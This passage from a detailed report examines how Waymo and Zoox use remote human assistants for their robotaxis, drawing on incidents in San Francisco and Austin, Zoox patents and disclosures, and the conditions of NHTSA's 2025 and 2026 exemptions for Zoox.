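People trying to reach Waymo also faced delays. The city's emergency management department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The department's director, Mary Ellen Carroll, gave these figures at a city hearing on 2 March, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, sent Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana five texts in three hours about blocked streets, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

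SFCTA wrote that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In its January filing, Waymo had declined to speculate about the effect on first responders and said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also slowed its answers to hotline calls. This suggests that the two services share staff or systems, so an event that strands the cars can also prevent firefighters from getting through. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 50-minute wait with the 30 seconds he said state law requires.

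#### What Waymo disclosed and changed

At the January conference, Stoddard had refused to say how often the cars stopped. The judge, Robert Mason, asked whether even a bare number, such as 75 vehicles, would be confidential. Stoddard said it would, because competitors could combine it with a map of the dark signals to work out how Waymo uses its fleet. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily published the number but reserved the right to keep similar data secret in future.

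At the city hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". Cooper said Waymo had waited to stop service because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Waymo's representatives still declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

By the end of January, Waymo had added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. It had also added a way to mark a whole area as having lost power, so that cars there need to ask less often. Waymo told the hearing that it had also trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

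Marking the area addresses the cause Waymo identified, because it gives the cars information that an assistant would otherwise have to confirm at one junction after another. But people will check fewer crossings, so the cars will rely more on their software to interpret each junction, including any police officer directing traffic. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark signals that day, which is some evidence that they can manage with fewer checks, but the company has not said how many of those crossings an assistant confirmed.

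Reducing the number of requests also does little in an emergency when the cars need real help. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance, whose members compete with Waymo, told the CPUC that no company could keep enough remote operators ready for an event such as a major earthquake. Extra staff would have to be trained and certified in advance and would be idle most of the time.

### The Austin shooting, March 2026

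In the last incident only one car was stuck, and a person at Waymo responded quickly. Early on a Sunday morning in March 2026, emergency crews were responding to a mass shooting in Austin. A Waymo car picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance. The main account, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, draws on a bystander's video that Waymo and the Austin police confirmed.

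A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo's specialists, as the company's guide for first responders instructs. The officer got into the car about 30 seconds later. It took nearly another minute, with Waymo's help, to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. The ambulance found another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences.

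Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The local ambulance service told Axios that it trains its crews to deal with stopped driverless vehicles. Cooper Lohr, an analyst at Consumer Reports, called the blockage "an unacceptable operational failure". Waymo later declined to attend a public meeting about it.

The reports do not establish whether the car requested help before the officer arrived, or whether an assistant proposed a path that the software rejected. Axios wrote that the car "got stuck thinking" because it was trying to do two things at once, but that describes how the car looked from outside. It is consistent with a pending request, a rejected suggestion or no contact at all. The incident therefore provides no evidence about whether the onboard software rejects assistants' suggestions, although a record of the messages between the car and the operations centre would.

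The Austin incident does support Waymo's claim that its staff do not drive remotely. If an agent in Arizona or Michigan had been able to drive the car, this was an obvious time to do so. Waymo's 2 mph tool is only for cars stranded on high-speed roads. The remote staff could instead help the officer switch the car to manual driving, a power Waymo had described in its January 2024 filing.

Because Waymo's remote staff do not drive its cars, someone has to go to a car that is blocking an ambulance and will not move by itself. A remote driver might have cleared the road before the officer arrived, but would have had to manoeuvre among frightened pedestrians over a delayed mobile connection. Anyone who broke into the system could also have misused the remote controls. Waymo has accepted slower recovery to avoid those risks. In Austin the ambulance only had to take a detour, partly because an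 officer trained to move the car was nearby.

In San Francisco, first responders had to do the same work while they had many other emergencies. Carroll said they had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, and Waymo's representatives agreed at the March hearing that the company relied on first responders too much. One solution raised there was for Waymo to pay workers from companies such as the delivery service DoorDash to go out to stalled cars.

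## Zoox's public account of its TeleGuidance staff

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so a police officer cannot take the wheel of one that is blocking a street, as an officer did in Austin when a Waymo car stopped in front of an ambulance. Zoox therefore depends heavily on remote help to get a stuck vehicle moving again. It calls this help TeleGuidance and the assistants who provide it tacticians. In August 2026 Zoox began charging passengers in Las Vegas, and it plans to expand the paid service to San Francisco, Austin and Miami, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*.

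Zoox has described the work of its TeleGuidance staff in a 2024 safety report on its operations, a journal post called "Humans in the loop" and a video, *Code to Road*, about the tacticians' tools and procedures. Zoox's job notices for TeleGuidance engineers link to the video. The New York Times, which visited Zoox for an article in September 2024, gave the clearest example of what a tactician does.

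### The construction zone

In the newspaper's example, which NextDraft's *Me and My RC* quotes, a Zoox vehicle comes to a construction zone it has not seen before. A technician in the command centre receives an alert and draws a line across the screen with a mouse, which sends the vehicle a new route around the construction. NextDraft asked whether this meant that people were "basically being driven around in remote control cars".

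According to Zoox, the automated driving system (ADS) decides whether to follow the technician's line and plans the steering and speed itself. If a worker steps out from behind a digger, the ADS has to detect them and brake. The technician still makes an important choice, such as which side of the cones the vehicle should pass. The line is a path suggestion, the same kind of input that Waymo said it kept for its most complex cases.

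### The design in Zoox's patent

*Interactions Between Vehicle And Teleoperations System* (Lockwood, Gogna and colleagues, 2022), a patent application by Zoox employees, describes a similar construction zone in much more detail. The US patent office granted it in November 2023 as US 11809178 (Lockwood, Gogna and colleagues, 2023). A patent shows a design that a company wants to protect, which is not necessarily the system in its vehicles. This one belongs to a family of applications that began in July 2017, so Zoox may have changed the design since.

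The vehicle in the patent drives inside a "driving corridor", a strip of road with virtual boundaries that its software draws from map and sensor data. The software also calculates a confidence level, based on the probability that the vehicle can get past whatever is ahead. When confidence falls below a threshold, for which the inventors suggest values such as 75% or 90%, the vehicle slows or stops and requests guidance. At the construction zone, the exchange goes like this:

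1. The vehicle detects traffic cones and a person in its lane, and its confidence drops to 35%.
2. The remote worker, whom the inventors call a teleoperator, sees an animated view of the scene, an overhead view and live video.
3. Another vehicle is approaching on the far side of a double yellow line, so the teleoperator widens the corridor the other way, onto the shoulder.
4. The vehicle generates several possible trajectories inside the wider corridor and calculates a confidence level for each.
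5. It selects the best one, at 95%, and drives past the construction.

Widening a corridor leaves more to the software than drawing a line does, because the vehicle still finds its own way through the space the teleoperator opens up. The technician in the newspaper's account drew a line, which specified the path. Zoox may have moved from corridors to lines, or it may offer both, since Lockwood and colleagues also allow a teleoperator to propose a trajectory.

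The patent includes several other inputs. The right-hand column gives the likely effect of each on the vehicle's planning.

| Teleoperator's input | Example in the patent | Effect on planning |
|---|---|---|
| Mark an area to avoid | A virtual wall around someone changing a tyre | Less space to plan in |
| Tell the vehicle to ignore an object | A ball of paper in the road | One obstacle fewer |
| Approve or decline a plan | The vehicle's own line around an obstacle | A decision on a manoeuvre it has already planned |
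| Modify a rule | Permission to use the shoulder | One restriction fewer |
| Suggest an action | Creeping forward or sounding a warning to move a dog | A manoeuvre the vehicle had not chosen |

Lockwood and colleagues group these exchanges by how much the person contributes. A teleoperator can instruct the vehicle, collaborate with it by trading information and proposals, or just confirm its conclusions. The person's contribution can shrink as the vehicle gains experience. A vehicle requests guidance when it encounters something new, and when a similar event occurs later, it can propose its own solution and request only approval.

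The confidence threshold may allow the vehicle to refuse a teleoperator's guidance. If a wider corridor contains no trajectory with high enough confidence, the vehicle can stay where it is. The patent's dog example includes the possibility that widening the corridor might not raise confidence above the threshold. But the threshold offers less protection when the teleoperator's input changes the confidence calculation. If a teleoperator tells the vehicle to ignore a crumpled sheet of paper that is covering a brick, the mistake raises the vehicle's confidence.

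The inventors' wording varies on how far the vehicle must obey. In the description, they mostly write of guidance and proposals, including an alternative path "for evaluation and possible execution by the vehicle". In the legal claims of the published application, the remote signal can contain a "command" to ignore an object or follow a revised trajectory. Patent lawyers often draft claims broadly, so this does not establish that a Zoox vehicle has to obey a tactician, but it makes the patent weak evidence that the vehicle can always refuse.

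The most far-reaching power in the patent lets a teleoperations centre send a group of vehicles a lower speed limit or a different confidence threshold, or relax their policies on complying with traffic laws, all at once. This could be useful in a flood or a parade, when staff could not keep up with separate requests from every vehicle, but a single mistake would also affect the whole group. Zoox's 2026 descriptions of tacticians do not mention this power.

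### A person as a sensor

According to *Software Engineer*, a more recent Zoox job notice, the TeleGuidance team works on the vehicle's planning algorithms, the network, and the three-dimensional interface through which staff view the scene and send guidance. The network has to work over a "degradable cellular link", so Zoox expects its engineers to design for a connection that sometimes gets worse.

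Zoox's job notice *Senior/Staff Motion Planning Engineer, Teleguidance* describes combining "human sensor" data with the vehicle's planning in real time. The engineer writes code that runs on the vehicle and integrates guidance from "remote operators" into the planner. Another copy of the notice, *Motion Planning Engineer, TeleGuidance*, dates from September 2025, so Zoox was using this description while it was running driverless vehicles.

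The sensor comparison supports Zoox's claim that its staff do not drive, because a camera does not steer and a planner can give less weight to a camera whose data conflict with those from other sensors. Unlike a camera, however, a tactician can tell a vehicle that it may use the shoulder. A tactician who suggests a path is recommending an action as well as reporting a fact, and the notices do not explain how the planner weighs that recommendation against its own plan.

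### The letter to Senator Markey

Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, answered Senator Markey's questions on 3 March 2026. According to his letter, Zoox's TeleGuidance tacticians do not remotely operate or "tele-drive" the robotaxis. They use a secure tool to see and hear what the automated driving system (ADS) detects and to view its planned actions. They might assess a scene or suggest a path, and the ADS then determines "whether and how" to carry out the guidance safely.

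"Whether" means the vehicle can refuse guidance, and "how" means it can alter or delay it. McNamara had made the same claim for Waymo two weeks earlier. Nalevanko did not give an example of a refusal, say how many there had been, or describe the test that guidance must pass.

Zoox says its tacticians do not remotely drive a robotaxi when they help it on the road. Its federal exemption separately permits remote driving in limited circumstances, such as recovering a vehicle.

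Nalevanko gave more detail about what Zoox does when there are too many requests for its staff to handle. Zoox runs more than one TeleGuidance centre, all in the United States, and tracks how busy the tacticians are in real time. If demand rises too far, it can bring in more tacticians, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing availability early could avoid some of the trouble Waymo had during the San Francisco power cut, when it kept its service running for almost an hour after requests surged. But withdrawing vehicles from service does not free those already waiting at a junction, which may need help to return to their depot.

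According to the letter, tacticians need a driving licence and must pass driving record, background and drug checks. Zoox gives them extra training when it changes their tools or expands its service area, and it records all their inputs. Nalevanko wrote that the training met section 227.38(f) of California's rules, which the state replaced eight weeks later.

Nalevanko did not answer many of Markey's questions. He did not disclose how many tacticians Zoox had, how many vehicles each one supported, how often sessions took place or what share of them changed a vehicle's plan. He also gave no latency figures, although Waymo and May Mobility both provided them.

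Markey had also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Nalevanko neither described any nor said there had been none. He pointed to Zoox's crash reports to federal regulators, which he said would show "if and whether TeleGuidance played any role" in a reportable event. Zoox, like Waymo, does not ask regulators to keep the narratives in those reports confidential, but public narratives can still be incomplete. Waymo's public report on the fallen moped rider omitted the remote assistant's part. A tactician's mistake that ended without a crash might not appear in a crash report.

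### Guidance based on old images

Nalevanko responded to Markey's worry about outdated views of the street by saying that delay matters less for Zoox than it would for a company that drives its vehicles remotely. The ADS can operate without a connection and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition on its own, so nobody has to respond in time to prevent a collision. He added that even if a tactician's images or sound are out of date, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

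This is convincing at the construction zone for anything the sensors can detect. A worker walking at 3 mph covers nearly nine feet in two seconds, most of the width of a traffic lane. A line that was clear in a two-second-old picture could therefore run through the worker by the time the vehicle receives it, but the vehicle has a current view and can wait.

It is less convincing for facts that the vehicle cannot interpret, as with the school bus in Austin. Suppose a worker is directing traffic with hand signals that the vehicle cannot interpret, so it requests help. The tactician sees the worker wave the vehicle on and tells it to proceed, but by then the worker has raised a hand to stop it. The vehicle may be unable to detect that the guidance is now wrong. It would still brake for an oncoming truck, but it might enter the single open lane when it should have waited.

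Taken literally, Nalevanko's assurance that the vehicle never acts on guidance that conflicts with reality is broader than Waymo's. Waymo claimed that its cars could reject guidance their software assessed as unsafe, so a car could still follow mistaken guidance if the software missed the mistake. To never follow mistaken guidance, a vehicle would already need to have the right answer. The assurance makes more sense if it covers only conflicts that the vehicle's sensors can detect.

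### Monitoring without being "in the loop"

Nalevanko wrote that TeleGuidance "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet" and provides assistance on request. In the next sentence he wrote that tacticians are not "in the loop" until the automated driving system sends them a request. That fits awkwardly with the monitoring he had just described and with the title of the journal post he cited, "Humans in the loop".

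The two statements are compatible if monitoring means keeping track of the vehicles' status and being in the loop means taking part in a decision about where a vehicle goes. One screen in Lockwood and colleagues' patent shows the speed, battery charge, occupied seats and trip progress of five vehicles. Someone watching that screen would know that a vehicle had stopped but would not be looking out for pedestrians.

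Zoox has also described monitoring in terms that suggest more than this. According to NHTSA (2025), Zoox wrote in its exemption request that tacticians would monitor the operation "to ensure passenger and vehicle safety". NHTSA made it a condition that an attentive remote assistant be on duty at all times, ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over. Waiting for vehicles to request help would hardly meet that condition, because a vehicle that has misinterpreted a situation may not detect that it needs to stop.

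A tactician who watches a vehicle's surroundings to stop it in an emergency is doing part of a driver's work, as J3016 defines it. If the tactician instead sees on a map that a vehicle has been stationary for three minutes and checks on it, the work is closer to dispatching. Nalevanko did not explain which of these Zoox meant, or what tacticians may do if they spot a problem before the vehicle does.

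Lockwood and colleagues allow for an intermediate case in which the remote system infers that a vehicle needs help from signs such as a change in speed, even if the vehicle has not asked. If Zoox uses a similar system, "request" in the letter may include alerts that the vehicle did not send. Koopman names Zoox in an essay disputing the industry's claim that remote assistants provide only on-demand hints and have no role in safety. Zoox's exemption request gives that objection some support, since it assigned tacticians a safety purpose.

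### From teleoperation to TeleGuidance

Zoox used to describe this work in language that sounded more like remote control. At a Senate hearing in January 2018, Tim Kentley-Klay, then its chief executive, acknowledged that human command centres would be necessary "to deal with vehicles if they have an issue" and to help customers, the Las Vegas Sun reported. In its response to an NHTSA order with a November 2022 deadline, Zoox listed "teleoperations" among its daily operations, alongside maintenance and customer support.

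Zoox's patents from the same year use similar terms. *User Interface For Remote Vehicle Monitoring* (Austria, Kentley-Klay and colleagues, 2022) describes a screen for "remote vehicle monitoring and/or control". *Techniques for navigating vehicles using teleoperator instructions* (Gogna, Goldman and Orecchio, 2022) deals with vehicles that have stopped, for example to yield to another vehicle at a junction. An undated Zoox job notice, *TeleOps Tactician*, combines the old name for the work with the current job title. The successful applicant would help run a "remote monitoring and control system".

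These terms do not prove that Zoox staff once drove its vehicles remotely, since "teleoperation" was a loose term and patent applicants claim as much as they can. Lockwood and colleagues' application refers to teleoperators throughout, but its construction-zone procedure would count as remote assistance under J3016 if the vehicle kept performing the driving task.

Zoox also adopted the new vocabulary unevenly. In August 2025, NHTSA noted that Zoox called its remote assistants TeleGuidance tacticians. A month later, Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) told emergency crews they could use the audio system on the vehicle's doors to speak to a "remote operator". Zoox may just have wanted a plainer name that firefighters could remember.

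Zoox changed its wording again when it published its safety case framework in August 2026. Zoox (2026) describes tacticians as providing "high-level assistance" when a robotaxi "proactively asks" for it. Its example is "approving or suggesting an alternate route", whereas the March letter's example was a path for the robotaxi to follow. In J3016, planning a route is a strategic function outside the driving task, while a path around cones is much closer to planning a manoeuvre. "Route" therefore makes the job sound more remote from driving, although the two words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech and the newspaper also called the technician's line a route. Nothing in the framework suggests that tacticians have stopped drawing paths.

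Zoox also dropped the statement that TeleGuidance monitors the fleet. It attributed continuous monitoring to its operational safety programme as a whole, which removes the awkward pairing in Nalevanko's letter but leaves unclear what tacticians watch. The framework is less explicit than the letter about whether the vehicle can reject a suggestion. Zoox wrote that the robotaxi is "fully responsible for all driving decisions", which does not by itself mean that it can.

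### Counting a tactician's mistakes

The framework's main addition is its treatment of human error. Zoox estimates how many miles its vehicles will drive for each collision, injury and death, and compares the results with human driving. The estimate combines risks from the driving software, the vehicle's hardware and the company's operations. The operational risks include mistakes by tacticians and malfunctions in TeleGuidance tools. Zoox's engineers look for ways these could happen, then use those scenarios to design the interface and to train and test the staff.

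Zoox's account is more candid than the industry's 2023 best practice, which treats remote assistance as not safety-critical. Zoox includes tacticians' mistakes in the risk of a collision, which allows for the possibility that a vehicle will fail to reject some dangerous suggestions. If a vehicle could reject them all, those mistakes would add nothing to the risk.

The framework also describes a separate collision-checking system that might catch them. It uses its own perception and algorithms to examine the trajectory that the main software has planned, and can intervene if that trajectory is unsafe. Zoox does not explain how this applies to guidance from tacticians, but a check on the final trajectory should work whether or not a tactician influenced it. The system would be more reliable at stopping a vehicle from hitting a barrier than from disobeying a worker's hand signal.

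An example with invented figures shows how much the safeguards matter. Suppose a tactician gives a vehicle guidance once every 50 miles and 1% of that guidance is dangerously wrong, or one mistake every 5,000 miles. If the vehicle catches 99% of these mistakes, one gets through every 500,000 miles. If one in ten of the uncaught mistakes causes a collision, TeleGuidance adds one collision every five million miles. If the vehicle catches only 90% of the mistakes, TeleGuidance adds one collision every 500,000 miles.

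If everything else about the vehicle causes one collision every million miles, the combined rate is one every 833,000 miles with the better safeguards and one every 333,000 with the worse. A small difference in how often the vehicle catches mistakes can determine whether the whole system meets its target.

Driving experience alone may not be enough to measure the better of these two rates. Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of system design, told Axios that the company had three million miles of real-world data and quite high confidence in its predictions. If collisions happened once every five million miles, Zoox would more likely than not see none in three million. It would have to rely on tests in which tacticians deliberately send bad guidance, or on its logs of mistakes that caused no harm. The framework gives no figures for how often tacticians make mistakes or how many of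 those mistakes the vehicle catches.

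## What federal exemption papers allow Zoox staff to do

Zoox has not published how often its tacticians help a vehicle, but from August 2025 it had to report every unplanned instance to NHTSA. The agency made this one of 28 conditions for letting Zoox carry members of the public in a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Other conditions covered when staff may drive a vehicle remotely and required someone to be ready to stop it.

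### Why the vehicle needed an exemption

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which new vehicles in the United States must meet, are mostly written for vehicles with a human driver. The standard for brakes, for example, requires a brake pedal. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and in July 2022 Zoox announced that it had certified its robotaxi as compliant. NHTSA considered Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for doing this when it could have sought an exemption. The agency ordered the company to explain itself that September and opened an audit in March 2023.

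Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (5 June 2025) defends the certification as a reasonable reading of the standards. NHTSA had previously accepted that a driverless vehicle could do without a driver's seat and some manual controls, and Zoox argued that this left the rest of the rules ambiguous. NHTSA maintained that the vehicle still needed certain hand and foot controls, as well as aids to a driver's vision such as wipers and mirrors. Zoox applied for the exemption to settle the dispute, without conceding that NHTSA was right. NHTSA granted the exemption on 4 August 2025 for a demonstration service that could not keep passengers' fares.

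The resulting letter is better evidence of staff powers than Zoox's publicity because NHTSA set the terms and could revoke the permission if Zoox broke them. NHTSA (2025) also adopted J3016's definitions of remote assistance and remote driving, so both terms have a fixed meaning in the letter. Zoox had to ask permission for any change to its operation, including a change in the vehicles' capabilities, and allow the agency at least 45 days to answer.

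Zoox assured NHTSA that its vehicles would "remain in our direct control at all times", so it could resolve any safety concern quickly. In context, this clearly meant that Zoox would own and run the fleet, and it listed "teleguidance" among its daily operations alongside maintenance and customer support. Nine months later, in its letter to Senator Markey, Zoox instead stressed that the vehicle decides whether to follow a tactician's guidance.

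### Rovebot operation

NHTSA permitted remote assistance by trained Zoox employees (condition 5). Contractors like those who assist Waymo's cars from the Philippines would not qualify, although the published conditions do not specify where the employees must work.

NHTSA's next condition allowed remote driving "in limited circumstances", namely to recover or reposition a vehicle or carry out other short field operations. Zoox calls this "Rovebot operation".

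Condition 10 requires "fleet operations personnel" to be available at all times to travel to any vehicle. They must have a way to take control of it "as specified in Condition 6", the remote driving condition, and move it to a safe place. This suggests that field staff would do the remote driving, rather than tacticians in an operations centre. If a vehicle broke down in a traffic lane and a tactician could not get it going again, Zoox would send a field worker, who could stand nearby and use some kind of controller to move it to the kerb.

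J3016 would class anyone who manually moves a Zoox vehicle as a remote driver, even if they are only an arm's length away, because the vehicle has no driver's seat. The same term covers someone who parks a car by holding down a button on the key fob.

Other documents fit this reading. Zoox's September 2025 plan for emergency crews distinguishes remote operators, whom police can reach by telephone or through the vehicle's doors, from a Zoox Support Team that comes to the scene (Zoox, 2025). NHTSA also treated remote assistants and fleet operations personnel as separate groups when it set training requirements. Zoox told Markey that its tacticians do not "tele-drive" the robotaxis.

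This reading is still an inference, because NHTSA blacked out part of the remote driving condition and all of condition 8. The agency explained at the end of the letter that the redactions include restrictions on "the specific operational parameters for remote operations", for which confidential treatment had been requested. The hidden text might set a maximum speed or require the driver to stay within sight of the vehicle. It might also allow driving from a centre, which the visible wording does not rule out.

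Rovebot operation seems to conflict with Zoox's reason for leaving out a brake pedal. In its later application for a commercial exemption, summarised in the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*, the company explained that the vehicle is "designed never to be operated by a human driver". Under J3016, however, a person who manually moves the vehicle to the kerb is a human driver. Zoox presumably meant a driver sitting inside during normal service, who would have used the pedal.

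The label "driver" is a poor guide to risk. Waymo staff can use a tool from hundreds of miles away to prompt a stranded car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, and Waymo denies that this is remote driving. The Zoox employee at the kerb counts as a driver but can see the whole street and hear someone shout.

### Standing ready to stop a vehicle

Condition 7 allowed Zoox to operate its vehicles only while a trained remote assistant was on duty, attentive at all times and "prepared to initiate each Vehicle to stop, remain stopped, or pull over".

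"Initiate" suggests that the assistant gives the order and the ADS does the braking or steering. To pull over, the software would have to choose a gap in traffic and a place to park, so it would have more discretion than when ordered to stop. NHTSA's published conditions include no provision for the vehicle to refuse an order to stop, and letting it refuse would defeat the purpose, since a person is most likely to order a stop when the software has misjudged something. Zoox's general statement that the ADS decides "whether and how" to carry out guidance therefore probably does not apply to orders to stop.

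The power to keep a vehicle stopped addresses the failure in the Cruise crash of October 2023, when a car that had hit a woman set off again with her underneath. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), submitted that May, describes a related fault in Zoox's own vehicles. In rare cases, a vehicle that was stationary or moving at less than half a metre per second (about 1 mph) could lose track of a person lying right beside it and resume travel.

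Zoox argued that the risk did not arise at higher speeds, partly because if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and notify the teleguidance team "for closer review". Zoox was therefore relying on its remote staff as a safeguard against driving over somebody, which works only if the vehicle stays still until a person has looked. Cruise's car moved off too soon for any remote assistant to react, so a power to hold a vehicle still would not have prevented that first movement.

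These duties seem to conflict with Nalevanko's statement to Markey that tacticians are not "in the loop" until the ADS sends a request. They are compatible if "attentive" means being at the desk and responding promptly to whatever comes in. Even then, staff would respond to more than the vehicle's requests for guidance, since the impact alert comes from a separate system. NHTSA also recorded that audio contact with the "remote supervision center" was possible at any time. For example, a passenger whose coat was caught in a door could call, and the tactician would have good reason to stop the vehicle even though it had detected nothing wrong.

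Some dangers would produce neither an alert nor a call. In July 2026 Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles because they might fail to detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergencies, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management. NHTSA had barred the vehicles from driving in heavy smoke. A vehicle that had not detected smoke would not request help, so an empty one could drive towards a fire without a tactician being alerted. Somebody would have to spot the smoke on video, or hear about the fire from the emergency services, and act without being asked.

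The condition probably doesn't require staff to watch every vehicle's surroundings continuously, though that is its strictest reading. NHTSA initially capped vehicles in operation at 50, and one person dividing attention equally among 50 video feeds could give each 1.2 seconds a minute. Preventing collisions that way would take nearly one person per vehicle. The condition makes more sense as a defence against trouble that develops over minutes, such as a spreading fire, a flooded street or a police officer asking for a road to be kept clear. The published text includes no staffing ratio, though the redacted parts may include one.

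Staff also need a working connection to order a vehicle to stop. Zoox had to report each time a vehicle lost contact with its operations centre for longer than 15 seconds. At 45 mph, the highest limit on the roads it could use around Las Vegas, a vehicle travels 990 feet in that time. Zoox did not have to report shorter breaks, but during those too, nobody could order the vehicle to stop and its safety depended entirely on the ADS.

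### The horn and the traffic laws

Condition 11, though minor, shows that the boundary between assisting and driving can be unclear. It required the vehicle to let "the ADS or remote assistant" sound a horn or another warning audible from at least 200 feet. J3016 counts using the horn as part of the driving task, so on a literal reading, a tactician who honked at a pedestrian would be driving. NHTSA evidently did not think so, since it reserved remote driving for field operations. Because the condition says "or", Zoox could also have met it by letting only the software use the horn.

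The letter gives remote staff less freedom to modify the vehicle's rules, a power that Zoox's patent describes with the example of permitting the vehicle to use the shoulder. NHTSA required the vehicles and their operation to obey all federal, state and local laws "at all times". It let the vehicles depart temporarily from their approved routes and weather limits in an emergency, but made no such exception for traffic law. A tactician could still lift restrictions that Zoox itself had programmed, such as a preference for avoiding driveways, and could approve a manoeuvre that local law allows. Permitting a vehicle to cross a solid line where the law forbids it would have put Zoox in breach of its exemption.

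### A record of every confirmation

On the 15th of each month, Zoox had to send NHTSA a report on the previous month's driving. Reportable events included unplanned shutdowns of the ADS, attempts to reach a minimal risk condition, unusually hard braking or acceleration, and any "unplanned input" from a person that helped a vehicle continue its trip or deal with a situation it could not manage.

NHTSA defined unplanned input broadly, as any occasion when a remote assistant "provides confirmation, assistance, or guidance, for any reason" at a time or place not planned before the trip. Even a tactician's two-second confirmation that a vehicle may pass a parked van counts as unplanned input. For each input, Zoox had to record when it began and ended, where it happened, the vehicle's speed beforehand, the software version and what prompted the event. It also had to report the miles each vehicle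 had driven and keep video of every event for at least four months.

NHTSA could use these records to calculate how often tacticians helped, how long they took and whether vehicles with newer software needed less help. Markey asked Zoox in February 2026 how often remote sessions took place. Nalevanko's reply in March did not include a figure, although by then Zoox should have been sending NHTSA the underlying records every month.

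The definition would also have avoided some of the confusion over Cruise's figures in 2023, because a request that lapses before anyone answers does not count as an input. The written descriptions might reveal changes to a vehicle's plan, but NHTSA did not ask for a separate count of them. It also did not ask how often a vehicle rejected or altered a tactician's suggestions, the figure that would best test Zoox's claim about refusal.

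The words "not pre-planned" may leave a gap. If Zoox arranged before a trip for a tactician to confirm every passage through a particular junction, it might not have to include those confirmations in the report, even though the vehicle depended on them.

A separate rule gave Zoox five business days to notify NHTSA when a vehicle stopped in a travel lane and could not proceed without outside assistance for more than two minutes. This rule is broader than California's "immobilization" category, which excludes stops that a remote assistant resolves without driving. If a tactician took three minutes to free a Zoox vehicle blocking a lane in San Francisco, Zoox would have had to report the stop to NHTSA but would not have had to count it as an immobilization in California.

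NHTSA does not appear to have published any of the monthly reports, and the letter does not commit it to doing so. Anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but Zoox could seek confidential treatment, as it did for parts of its application. TTD (2026), a group representing transport unions, urged NHTSA in April 2026 to refuse Zoox a commercial exemption and to require data on "remote human interventions", lost connections and vehicles clustering together. NHTSA was already entitled to the first two kinds of data from Zoox's demonstration fleet, but the public had no way to examine them before commenting on whether that fleet should grow.

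### The commercial exemption

Zoox applied for the commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after receiving the demonstration letter. It asked to be exempt from parts of eight safety standards, including those for wipers, mirrors, lights and brakes, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years. NHTSA announced the application in the notice of 11 March 2026 and invited comments for 30 days.

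The notice does not mention remote assistants. According to the Federal Register, Zoox described its "general operational procedures" in the application, and NHTSA then asked for more information about the vehicle, the automated driving system and operations. The public docket, NHTSA-2025-0523, contains redacted versions of the application and Zoox's answers. NHTSA also asked for comments on what terms it should impose but had not yet proposed any, so a commenter who wanted a limit on remote driving would have had to raise the subject themselves.

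NHTSA granted the exemption on 31 July 2026. The abstract in NHTSA (2026), the official record of the decision, mentions an "enhanced oversight condition" but not remote staff. The agency told Reuters that all of Zoox's remote operators must be in the United States, which is the clearest new rule about them. Zoox had told Markey in March that its TeleGuidance centres were already there, so the rule probably changed nothing in practice, but it does prevent Zoox from moving the work abroad. Waymo is unaffected because its cars have steering wheels and pedals and do not need this exemption.

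"Remote operators" is less specific than the terms in the 2025 letter. It could mean tacticians, remote drivers or both, but staff who have to walk up to a vehicle in Las Vegas are in the United States either way.

| Subject | Demonstration letter, August 2025 | Commercial exemption, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | Listed vehicles only, with no more than 50 operating at first | Up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years |
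| Fares | Zoox could not keep them | Allowed, subject to state and local approval |
| Remote staff | Assistants had to be trained Zoox employees; no published rule on location | All remote operators must be in the United States |
| Service area | Three named areas, with detailed routes withheld | Zoox must publish maps |
| Reporting | Crashes, stops in traffic and every unplanned input | Crashes, inappropriate stops and other issues |
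| Changes to the terms | NHTSA's permission, on 45 days' notice | Operational Authorizations, which NHTSA can update |

The right-hand column combines the official record with Reuters' summary in Carrier Management. An item missing from the news summary may well still be in the detailed terms. This possibility matters most for the duties to stand ready to stop a vehicle and to report confirmations. Permission under the demonstration letter expired on 4 August 2026, four days after the commercial exemption took effect. From then on, those duties applied only where NHTSA had renewed them or written them into the new terms.

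### Terms that can change

The new terms on staff powers most likely belong in an Operational Authorization, which NHTSA introduced because it considered fixed conditions unsuitable for software that keeps changing. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the exemption itself contains a permanent condition subjecting the vehicles to continuing oversight, while the authorization sets working rules that NHTSA can revise as the technology develops or safety problems arise. The agency said it would issue the first authorization at the same time as the grant. It modelled the approach partly on the programme that produced the 2025 letter, so the authorization may well include similar conditions on remote driving and stopping.

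According to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, the agency places each authorization in the public docket when it issues it. The Federal Register's 1 August check of the docket listed nine supporting documents, none of which was an authorization. They included Zoox's answers to NHTSA, an owner's manual and training material for emergency crews. No later authorization for Zoox appears to be public either.

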